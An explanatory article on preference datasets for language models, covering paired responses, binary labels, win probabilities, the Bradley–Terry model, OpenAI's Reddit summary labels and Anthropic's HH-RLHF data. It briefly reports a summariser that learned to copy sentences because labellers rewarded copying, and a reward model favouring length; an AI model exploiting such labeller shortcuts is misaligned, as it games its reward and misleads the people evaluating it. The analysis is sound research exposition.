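# Preference datasets for language models: paired responses, binary labels and win probabilities

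## What a preference dataset records and what a win probability means

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between pairs of texts, usually written by language models. Each record holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a binary preference label that marks which response a labeller preferred. The labeller can be a person or another language model. Developers use these records to train language models to give the kind of answer labellers like, and to rank finished models against one another.

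The sample record in PyTorch's documentation page *Preference Datasets* has a prompt x, "What do I do when I have a hole in my trousers?", and two responses, y0 ("Take them off.") and y1 ("Fix the hole."). The label ℓ is 1 because the labeller preferred y1. It would be 0 if the labeller had preferred y0. Real records have the same four parts, but the prompt may be an entire conversation up to the point where the model has to reply.

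Comparisons are popular because they are cheap to collect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) similarly note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that most people can say which answer they prefer, but far fewer can score answers consistently. But each label carries only one bit, so estimating probabilities takes many labels or some strong assumptions.

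### Where a record comes from

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe the making of a record with four distributions. The collector draws a prompt from a distribution p(x), for instance by sampling from a log of user requests. Two generators, p(y0 | x) and p(y1 | x), each produce a response. Then comes the labeller, whose behaviour is the distribution p(ℓ | x, y0, y1), the chance of each label for that prompt and that pair. The probability of the whole record is the product:

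p(x, y0, y1, ℓ) = p(x) · p(y0 | x) · p(y1 | x) · p(ℓ | x, y0, y1)

The collector fully controls the prompts and both generators, but can influence the labeller's distribution only indirectly, by choosing whom to hire, how to word the instructions and which answer options to show.

The two generators may be the same model, and in open datasets they often are. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard way to collect training data as sampling two answers from one fine-tuned model and showing both to a labeller. The numbering of y0 and y1 then carries no information. When the generators are different models, each label also counts as a win for one model over the other, so the record can be used to rank them.

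Most machine learning starts from examples of what the developer wants, such as good translations for a translation system. A preference dataset instead contains pairs of responses and records which response in each pair did better. Both responses may be poor. For example, "Fix the hole." beat "Take them off.", but it is not much help to someone who cannot sew.

### The triple, and what it leaves out

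Training software usually stores the record as a triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) write out the conversion in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*. It takes the labelled record (label, two responses, prompt) and reorders the responses so that the winner comes first. The label is then superfluous because it would have the same value in every row.

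Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the TRL training library, names the columns "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected". In its example, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". A variant has no prompt column and includes the prompt in both texts instead. PyTorch's format also does this, starting both conversations with the same prompt. The main training methods need only this triple. Developers use it to train reward models, which are networks that score a response to a prompt. They also use it for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that adjusts the language model without a separate reward model.

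The triple leaves out some of what a labelling session produces, including display order. Suppose a labeller picks "Fix the hole." 80% of the time when it is on the left of the screen and 60% of the time when it is on the right. If both orders are equally common, the triples show a preference of 70%, and no analysis of them can recover the two separate rates. This position bias varies between labellers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two language models act as judges on 29 questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the response shown first won the majority of trials on 21 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17, which could easily happen by chance. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in model answers, randomised the order for its human labellers, which balances out the bias in the average but does not remove it from individual labels.

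The labellers in *LLMAdBench* could also declare a tie, but the triple cannot record one. Whoever converts the answers has to discard the ties or break them arbitrarily. If 35 people out of 100 prefer y1, 15 prefer y0 and 50 see no difference, y1 wins 70% of the comparisons when ties are discarded, but 60% when each tie counts as half a win for each response. Hu and colleagues count half a win for each response in the extreme case where the two are identical.

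A file of triples also omits the strength of each preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants compared responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the pairs again. They favored the same response as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had first called one response slightly better. The study then tested models only on the "much better" comparisons. That selection would be impossible with triples, which record strong and slight preferences in the same way.

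The triple also omits who gave the label, so a hundred triples may record the opinions of a hundred people or of one.

Hugging Face's guide describes an "unpaired preference" format, in which each row has a prompt, a single response and a label of true or false. The library includes a tool that splits every triple into two such rows. Splitting changes the meaning of the binary label, which now marks a response as good or bad, whereas the original label marked it only as better or worse than one other response.

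### What "70%" can mean

The preference probability is the chance that a labeller prefers one given response to another for a given prompt. In symbols, with ≻ for "preferred to":

p(y1 ≻ y0 | x) = p(ℓ = 1 | x, y0, y1)

Pukdee and colleagues show that triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response are enough to define a win probability. For one prompt and one pair of responses, y1's win probability is the number of times y1 was chosen over y0, divided by the number of times the two were compared. Often they were compared only once. Hu and colleagues note that some public datasets hold a single label for each pair. The estimate for such a pair can only be 0 or 1.

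When there are many labels and 70% of them favour y1, that figure may describe how a population divides. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) builds the preference probability from a population in which each person has a fixed ranking of all possible responses. A preference probability of 70% then means that 70% of people rank y1 above y0, and the only randomness is in who the collector asks.

A win probability may also describe a single person. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started with one observer who compares the same two things many times, such as two weights or two handwriting samples, and does not always give the same answer. A win probability of 70% then means that the observer picks the same one in 70% of the comparisons. Thurstone extended the method to a group whose members judge each pair once, which requires the further assumption that the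 group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against ...". People who judge chatbot answers may well be split in this way over politics or over how long an answer should be.

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers both situations by defining the preference probability as the chance that a person h, picked at random from the population, prefers y1. If p_h is that person's own probability of choosing y1, the preference probability is the average of p_h over everyone. It equals a share of people only when every p_h is either 0 or 1.

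A win probability of 70% can describe two very different hypothetical groups of a hundred people. In one, seventy people always choose y1 and thirty always choose y0. In the other, everyone chooses y1 seven times out of ten. If each person gives one label, about 70% of the labels favor y1 in either group, and two different people agree at practically the same rate, 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. The collector can distinguish the groups only by asking the same person the same question twice. People in the first group always repeat their answer, while people in the second repeat it 58% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a retest figure of 58.6% for slight preferences, which is about what the second group would produce, although the study had only ten participants and also let them answer "about the same". A developer who trains one model to give y1 to everybody fails the same thirty people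 in the first group every time, when a different answer could serve them better, but the second group has no such minority.

When a language model does the labelling, repeating the same comparison and counting that one judge's verdicts can also give a win probability such as 70%. Much of the variation between verdicts depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each word. Yagubyan tested two judges at a temperature of 1, running every comparison fifty times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but these reversals were unevenly spread. The median question had 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, while for each judge 8 of the 29 questions had more than 20%. The order of the responses was shuffled between trials, so some of the reversals may be due to position bias rather than chance.

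A model judge's verdicts often change between runs even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick its most likely word. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 pairs ten times each, with identical inputs. The verdict stayed the same for 40 pairs, and for the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which reviews such experiments, mentions one in which judges running on local machines showed no variation at temperature zero. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining variation comes from how the provider's servers group requests and round numbers. A model judge's 70% therefore depends on the temperature the user sets and the hardware that runs the model.

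A model's vote share need not match any share of people. Li and colleagues compared vote shares from Gemma-2-9B with a known distribution of preferences. They measured calibration as the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The gap was 0.140 with ten votes per pair and 0.137 with thirty. Extra votes estimate the model's own tendencies more precisely but don't bring the vote shares much closer to the target. Training the model on labels from the target distribution reduced the gap to 0.088. The target population was simulated by having Gemini 2.5 Flash answer as randomly drawn personas, so these gaps don't measure how far the vote shares would be from the preferences of a human population.

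### From pairs to models: the win rate

A preference probability belongs to one prompt and one pair of responses. To compare whole models, evaluators take an average. The win rate of a model is its average preference probability against an anchor, the fixed model or set of responses that serves as the opponent:

win rate = average of p(y ≻ y0 | x), with x drawn from p(x), y from the model and y0 from the anchor

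In practice, the evaluator draws some prompts, gets a response to each from the model and its competitor, collects preference labels, and reports the share of comparisons the model won. Zhang and Ranganath argue that any sound evaluation based on preference data alone must be some version of this average.

A figure of 70% can also come from averaging over prompts. If labellers unanimously prefer a model's response on seven prompts out of ten and unanimously prefer the other response on the remaining three, the model's win rate is 70%, although no labeller was in doubt and no pair has a preference probability near 70%. The win rate is the same if labellers split 70 to 30 in the model's favour on every prompt.

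The win rate also depends on the choice of prompts. A model that beats the anchor 90% of the time on programming questions and 50% of the time on poems has a win rate of 70% on an even mixture of the two, but 60% if only a quarter of the prompts concern programming. A tougher anchor would also lower the win rate. A win rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompts, anchor and labellers were used.

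Win rates are much steadier than single labels. If the labels are independent, the standard error of a 70% win rate is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / n, about 14 percentage points for ten labels and 1.4 for a thousand. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the judge's verdict changed between reruns on a fifth of the pairs, yet the same model came out ahead in all ten reruns. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its human labels into random halves, and the two halves gave nearly the same preferences among ways of placing an advertisement, with a reliability of 0.966 or higher on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both checks can detect noise but not a bias shared by all the labels, such as a preference for the response in first place, because that bias would affect every rerun and every half in the same way.

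### The Bradley–Terry model

With one label per pair, there is no estimating preference probabilities pair by pair. The usual way out is to assume that a single number for each response, its score, governs every comparison in which the response takes part. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that the preference probability is the logistic function of the difference between two scores:

p(y1 ≻ y0 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y0)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

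Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 0.85 gives 70%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Equivalently, each response has a positive "strength", e raised to the power of its score, and the probability that y1 is preferred is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A response with strength 7 therefore beats one with strength 3 70% of the time.

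The idea is much older than language models. Thurstone supposed that an observer's impression of a handwriting sample varies from one occasion to the next, and that the sample that makes the better impression at the time wins. If this variation follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the share of wins can be used to calculate how far apart two samples are on a scale of quality. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the logistic version to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it is named after them. It differs mathematically from Thurstone's simplest case in the curve that turns a gap in scores into a probability, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

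To find the scores, one looks for those that make the observed labels most probable. For a dataset of n triples the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

log-likelihood = sum over i = 1, …, n of log σ(r(x_i, chosen_i) − r(x_i, rejected_i))

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the scores assign to the labeller's choice. A choice with probability 0.9 contributes −0.105, and one with probability 0.1 contributes −2.303, so the fit penalizes confident mistakes most. The formula uses only the triple. If y1 wins k out of m labels against y0, and nothing else constrains their scores, the best fit gives y1 a probability of exactly k/m of being preferred.

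That last fact causes trouble when every pair has only one label. The best fit for a single win is a probability of 1, which requires an infinite lead in score. Hamilton and colleagues state that for scores to be finite, however the items are divided into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. Pairs of responses that are labeled once and never compared with anything else cannot meet this condition. A reward model gets around the problem by sharing information between records instead of holding a separate score for each response. Rafailov and colleagues describe the common design, a language model with an added final layer that outputs one number, so all the scores come from the same weights. A label on one pair then shifts the scores of similar responses to other prompts, and raising one score without limit would worsen the fit on other pairs.

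The labels determine the scores only up to a constant. Add 100 to the score of every response to the trousers prompt, and each difference stays what it was:

(r(x, y1) + 100) − (r(x, y0) + 100) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y0)

Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, and so the log-likelihood too. The constant can be different for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues showed more generally that two score functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt. Labels that compare responses to the same prompt therefore can't show whether a reply to a question about trousers is better than a reply to a question about taxes. If a reward model gives one of them 5 and the other 2, the data don't support that gap. Thurstone had already noted that the origin of the scale is arbitrary, and developers often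 fix it by shifting the scores so that they average zero. Multiplying the scores, however, does change the probabilities. Doubling them all would turn a lead of 0.85 into 1.7, and a preference probability of 70% into 85%.

### A comparison that nobody made

The model's assumption lets it predict new comparisons. For example, suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C. Labellers preferred A to B in 6 of 10 labels and B to C in 7 of 10, but nobody compared A with C.

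The odds of A over B are 6 to 4, or 1.5, and the odds of B over C are 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds is the difference in scores. Score differences add, so odds multiply, and the odds of A over C are 1.5 × 7/3 = 3.5. This is a probability of 3.5 / 4.5, or about 0.778, the figure that Zhang and Ranganath give for the same pair of probabilities. The scores give the same result. If C has a score of 0, then B has 0.847, A has 0.847 + 0.405 ≈ 1.253, and σ(1.253) ≈ 0.778.

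Hamilton and colleagues relay an argument by Thomas Jech that helps explain the multiplication. It compares A and C through their results against B. If A beats B and B beats C, that counts as a win for A over C, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If A loses to B and B loses to C, that counts as a win for C, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The argument leaves out the other cases, in which B either beats both or loses to both. A's share of the decided cases is 0.42 / 0.54, which is 0.778. The simplest version of Thurstone's bell-curve model gives 0.782.

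Twenty labels are too few to justify reporting the prediction to three decimal places. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.96, which would narrow to about 0.74 to 0.81 with a thousand labels on each of the two pairs. This calculation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The labels on A–B and B–C cannot test that assumption, because two score differences can always reproduce two observed shares exactly. If each person has a fixed ranking of the responses, the same 60% and 70% are compatible with anything from 30% to 100% of people preferring A to C. Finding the true figure requires showing labellers A and C side by side.

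## Reddit summaries: how paid labellers' choices became binary labels

OpenAI's dataset of Reddit summaries, released in 2020, builds on an earlier experiment with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train software to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one in which better things happened. Nine hundred of these comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to train the robot to do backflips.

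The contractors who labelled most of the tasks could give four answers: left, right, "tie" and "can't tell". For a task where the robot has to balance a pendulum, they were told to expect many ties between clips where the pendulum had already fallen, and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen. Each record holds the two clips and a distribution μ over {1, 2}. If the person preferred the first clip, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0. For a tie, both are one half. Pairs the person could not compare were left out of the database.

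The one half is a soft label, meaning a label that is a probability instead of a binary choice. Christiano and colleagues chose the scores that minimise

loss = − sum over records of [μ(1) · log p(clip 1 preferred) + μ(2) · log p(clip 2 preferred)]

For a clear choice, the loss is the negative log-likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. For a tie, the loss is lowest (0.69) when the model gives each clip a probability of 50%, and it rises to 1.20 when the model gives either clip 90%. Training on a tie therefore moves the two scores closer together.

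The clips had no common prompt and generally started from different situations, so a label could connect the scores of two quite different moments in a game. Labels that compare two replies to the same prompt can't connect the scores of replies to different prompts.

### Allowing for random answers

Christiano and colleagues made one change to the Bradley–Terry model. They assumed that a person has a 10% chance of answering at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. A random answer favours each clip half the time, so for a score lead of d the probability becomes

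p = 0.9 · σ(d) + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.9 · σ(d) + 0.05

The logistic function σ(d) lies between 0 and 1, so p lies between 0.05 and 0.95. The term matters most for large leads:

| Score lead | Probability, plain model | Probability with random answers | Loss from a contrary label, plain model | Loss from a contrary label with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 68% | 1.21 | 1.14 |
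| 2 | 88% | 84% | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 5.01 | 2.88 |

In the plain model, the loss from one accidental wrong choice on an obvious pair grows without limit as the better response's lead in score increases. The extra term caps that loss at −log 0.05, or about 3.0, so a few careless answers distort the scores less.

The term also changes the lead that best fits a given share of labels. If 70% of labels favour one clip, the best-fitting lead is 0.96 instead of 0.85, because the term explains some of the dissent as carelessness. The best-fitting lead is still infinite for unanimous labels, and is now infinite for any share of 95% or more, unless other comparisons limit the scores. The 10% is an assumption, not a measured error rate.

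### A shortcut in the first summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, training a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts using up to 60,000 human labels. Labellers hired through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. The later Community Alignment dataset splits this kind of choice into pairs. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labellers often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the model's output changed.

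People often disagreed about which of the four summaries was best. On the Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller 38%, compared with 25% for random picks. (These figures come from the paper's appendix; its main text gives 46% for researchers with labellers.) The gap between 46% and 38% is too small to establish that the labellers shared a rule the researchers did not use, since the standard errors are two and five points.

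The summaries give better evidence of such a rule. The model trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences in its Reddit summaries 71% of the time. Labellers had instructions to penalise false statements but not copying, and they could work quickly by checking only whether a summary was copied. Copying did keep most summaries truthful. The researchers found 26 of 30 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But labellers preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of posts, and preferred a post's first three sentences to the human-written summary on 97%. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were not judging the kind of quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

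The 96% is the share of posts on which a majority of the three labellers preferred the model. Taking the majority exaggerates a lead. For example, if each label independently favoured the model with probability 0.88 on every post, the majority would favour it with probability 3 · 0.88² − 2 · 0.88³, or 96%.

Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed the practice of collecting labels while the model trained. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model. They recommended collecting labels in large batches instead.

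### How the researchers built the Reddit dataset

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed that advice. They started with about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). About two thirds of these posts concern relationships. The writer's summary of each post is the reference summary.

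The candidate responses were the reference summaries, summaries from models trained to imitate them (supervised models), and summaries from models trained on labels from earlier rounds. Some candidates were the ones an earlier reward model scored highest among up to 512 samples. The label counts for the final reward model in the paper's appendix add up to about 64,700. About 44% of these labels compare a reference summary with a model's summary, and 41% compare two summaries from the same model. The rest compare summaries from different models.

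Labels on old models' output may be a poor guide to new models. Christiano and colleagues had seen this in the video game Pong, where labels collected only at the start of training sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score. Stiennon and colleagues therefore kept adding summaries from newer models, but had no systematic plan for choosing them.

The researchers defined a good summary by their own judgement, and hired labellers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. They recruited from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid by the hour so that labellers earned nothing extra by rushing. New labellers were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed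 with them often enough.

During the main work, a labeller first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. The labeller then read the post and rated the pair on a nine-point scale, from confident that summary A was better to confident that summary B was better. Each labeller got 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers and show them where they disagreed. Labellers could ask about hard cases in a chat room or during office hours, and the researchers fired the weakest performers.

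To check whether labellers' standards were shifting over the months, the researchers included comparisons between supervised models and reference summaries in most batches. Each side's share of wins stayed roughly constant. This method would not detect a bias the labellers had from the start.

### From nine points to one bit

The released files keep much of this detail. Their documentation page, OpenAI's *summarize from feedback*, shows a sample record with the choice (1), the confidence (8), a worker identifier, the batch, and the note "Unclear what happened." about one of the summaries. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced the project with open models, lists confidence values of 1 to 4 and 6 to 9 in the validation data, but no 5.

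Huang and colleagues took a value of 1 to mean very low confidence, and were surprised that their largest reward model correctly predicted 79.5% of the labels with that value. Its accuracy was 76.5% at 9, but only 58–59% at 4 and 6. This pattern makes sense if both ends of the scale, 1 and 9, mark a confident choice and values near 5 mark hesitation.

The reward model's training used only the side of the scale that the labeller chose, so a barely favoured summary and an obviously better one received the same label. The loss was the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, without Christiano and colleagues' half-and-half labels for ties or their allowance for random answers. DPO's loss has the same logarithmic form, and *ROPO* (2024) illustrates how sensitive it can be to wrong labels. When 20% of the labels were artificially corrupted, DPO's win rate fell by 14.4%, while a method designed to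 tolerate such errors lost at most 2.4%.

After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. Huang and colleagues did this by computing the references' mean score and correcting for it with a constant in the reward model's last layer. Shifting every score by the same constant leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

A score of zero is the average for reference summaries across posts, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that a summary is better than the reference for its own post. Suppose that the references for two posts score +1 and −1. A summary of the first post that scores 0.5 has a 38% chance of beating its reference, σ(−0.5), while a summary of the second post with the same score has an 82% chance, σ(1.5). Ziegler and colleagues had also rescaled their scores to a variance of 1, which does change the implied probabilities.

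### How often people agreed

On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (with a standard error of two points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (four points). Given these errors, the difference doesn't show that labellers were better than researchers at predicting a researcher's choice. Over the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The labeller and researcher figures exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent, and including them would probably have lowered agreement.

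Agreement depended heavily on the pair. The least proficient labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied samples from the same model trained on feedback. The most proficient agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest, which were between a supervised model's sample and the reference. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time on the same kinds of pairs, and about 95% of the time when they discussed the comparisons first. Because of that discussion, the 95% doesn't measure how often they would have agreed independently.

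One hard pair summarises a post by a bride who fears she will cry while shopping for a dress, because she has no mother to go with her. Summary A says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party, which covers more of the post but is inaccurate. Summary B says she will "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. With only one label, either summary could have entered the dataset as the better one.

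Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If each pair has one better summary, everyone picks it with probability q, and mistakes are independent, then two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 72% when q is about 83%. The majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. If people were instead unanimous on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, two people would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority vote would not raise agreement. At least some of the disagreement was therefore error that extra labels can average out.

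Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) later studied the pairs with repeated labels in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that a mixture of high- and low-agreement pairs produced the most accurate reward model, and low-agreement pairs alone produced the least accurate.

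### Why throwing out doubtful labels did not help

Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but removing them generally made the reward model less accurate. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with the others did not help either. A label that is right 60% of the time still contains some information, and many of the errors can average out in a large dataset.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how wrong labels affect a trained summariser. They treated the labels from a reward model trained on the Reddit preferences as correct, corrupted a chosen share of them, and trained a summariser on the result. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained summariser beat the model it started from more than half the time. Below 30% wrong labels, adding ten percentage points of error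 lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. They used the same reward model to pick the winners, so these win rates don't measure what people would prefer.

Filtering by confidence helped with some types of error in these experiments, so the result for the Reddit labels does not always hold. Filtering can also distort win probabilities. Gao and colleagues count every label for the lower-scoring summary as noise, but in the Bradley–Terry model the share of such labels shows how close the two scores are. If 40 out of 100 labels favour y0 and someone deletes them as mistakes, the estimated probability that the other summary is preferred rises from 60% to 100%.

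### Beating the reference summary

In the final test, Stiennon and colleagues compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size only 43% of the time. The supervised model had learned to imitate the references, and labellers would prefer a perfect imitation only half the time. Training on preferences doesn't have this limit, because the labels can favour summaries that are better than the reference.

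The two win rates also give an estimate for a direct contest between the models. If each model had a single Bradley–Terry score, the odds in favour of the smaller one would be (61/39) · (57/43), or about 2.07, which is a win probability of 67%. This is only an approximation because it treats all posts as alike.

Some of the advantage came from length. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries than the references, and within the limit of 48 tokens labellers tended to prefer longer ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labels with one term for each model and one for length. In the terms used here, it amounts to

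p(A's summary preferred to B's) = σ(s_A − s_B + b · log(length of A's summary / length of B's summary))

where s_A and s_B are scores for the two models and b measures the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term. With an invented b of 1, a model that wins 70% of comparisons with summaries 25% longer than its opponent's would win 65% at equal length. In the actual data, the adjustment lowered the feedback models' win rates against the references by about five points, and left the model with 6.7 billion parameters at about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between that model and the supervised model of the same size.

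The adjusted figure is not necessarily fairer, because longer summaries have more room for a post's important points, and labellers thought the feedback models' summaries were particularly good at covering these. But the reward model favoured length more than people did, a tendency also found in model judges. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time. The larger reward model preferred it only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

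A win over a reference summary means less when the reference is poor. Labellers gave the top score on a seven-point scale to 45% of the larger feedback model's Reddit summaries but only 23% of the references. The references for news articles had worse problems. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, and the researchers examined 20 cases where the preference was strong. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information not in the article.

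A win rate depends as much on the labellers as on the anchor. Ziegler and colleagues' copying model had won 96% against Reddit references, compared with 61% for the later 1.3-billion-parameter model. The higher rate doesn't mean the copying model summarised better, because the 2019 labellers rewarded copying, their votes were combined into majorities, and the references had not gone through the later project's filters.

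Researchers still use the Reddit posts, but often with judges other than the paid labellers. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) measured win rates against a supervised model's summaries, once with a reward model as the judge and once with GPT-4. For Llama-2-7B, training with ReMax gave a higher win rate than training with PPO under the reward model (69.6% against 63.6%), but a slightly lower one under GPT-4 (67.9% against 68.4%).

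## Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues: from graded choices to win probabilities

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes dialogues that the AI company Anthropic collected two years after the Reddit summary comparisons. Crowdworkers wrote the prompts themselves, whereas the Reddit labellers had compared summaries of other people's posts. They chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns, they saw two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, each with the whole dialogue so far as its prompt.

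Each choice therefore also determined the prompt for the next comparison. Comparisons from the same conversation share a labeller and much of their text, so they are not independent, and standard errors that assume independence will usually be too small.

The dataset, known as HH-RLHF, has a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part. For the first, workers asked for help with any task that could be done in text, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the second, they did "red-teaming", which means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. The replies came from three successive kinds of model:

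| Part | Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to behave as if it had first read examples of a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several replies (usually 16), as scored by a reward model trained on the base part | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained on the labels collected so far, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

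The later parts were meant to supply comparisons between good replies, which are harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of the held-out labels in the base part, 70% in the rejection-sampling part and 67% in the online part.

At one stage about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data, and a group of around 30 later received the high-priority tasks. So a preference probability estimated from this dataset mainly describes the choices of a few dozen people in the United States.

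### From a graded choice to one bit

Workers chose a button on a scale to show how strongly they preferred one reply over the other. They were instructed to choose a button near the middle if the two replies seemed equally helpful or unhelpful, so some of the mildest preferences were really ties.

Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the worker's preference was stronger than the weakest available. They gave every remaining comparison the same weight, regardless of preference strength. The dataset contains no ties.

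The effect of the first step is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a hundred workers judge one pair on a scale with four strengths on each side:

| | Strongest | Strong | Moderate | Weakest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer y1 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 60 |
| Prefer y0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 25 | 40 |

y1 has a win probability of 60% when every choice is counted. Leaving out the 45 weakest choices leaves 40 workers who prefer y1 and 15 who prefer y0, which gives 73%. Counting each of those 45 choices as a tie, worth half a win to each side, would give 62.5%.

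Dropping weak choices tends to push the estimate away from 50%, because near-guesses tend to split more evenly than firm choices. If the weak choices had split in the same 40 to 15 ratio as the others, the estimate would have stayed at 73%. The new estimate measures only how often workers prefer y1 when they see more than a slight difference.

The same step tends to remove pairs of nearly identical replies from the dataset, because raters mostly make weak choices between them. In Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments, a tie pulled two scores together. In this dataset, a reward model can learn that two replies are equally good only from firm labels that contradict one another, on the same pair or on similar pairs.

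Ignoring the remaining preference strengths doesn't change each reply's share of wins, but it removes any record of how strongly workers preferred it. Suppose nine in ten workers moderately prefer a reply because one sentence is slightly clearer, and in another comparison seven in ten strongly prefer a reply because it leaves out a dangerous mistake. The first reply gets a win probability of 90% and the second gets 70%. A Bradley–Terry score fitted to binary labels measures how reliably people choose a reply, which can differ from how much better they think it is.

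People often reverse weak preferences when asked again, which is one reason to distrust them. But for the Reddit summaries, dropping low-confidence labels generally made the reward model worse. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength harmed a reward model, and that reversing their labels helped. Reversal should help only if most of those labels were wrong, since it would make no difference on average for pairs that people find equally good. The result therefore applies to labels that are probably wrong, and doesn't justify deleting every pair whose responses are close in quality.

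### When workers choose the worse reply

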